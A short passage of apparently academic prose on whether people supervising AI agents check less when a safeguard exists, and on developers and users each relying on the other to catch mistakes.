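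Some evidence from other settings suggests that people might check less when they have a safeguard. Drivers became more disengaged after a month with partial automation, and participants who knew about automatic security updates initially made fewer manual ones. But the difference in manual updates disappeared with experience, and neither study involved people supervising AI agents. Someone who has to sign off on an agent's work may behave quite differently from a driver on a quiet road. To measure the effect, researchers would have to give people the same agent with and without a safeguard, and record how often they check and which mistakes they miss.

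Developers may in turn rely on users. Kroll and colleagues criticise approaches to AI safety that leave users to notice and control the risks. If a developer expects users to catch what a filter misses, and users expect the filter to catch everything, both may fail to look for unusual mistakes. In the model of regulation, a minimum standard for both companies solved a similar problem, but a regulator can inspect a company's tests far more easily than it can make millions of users read an agent's work.
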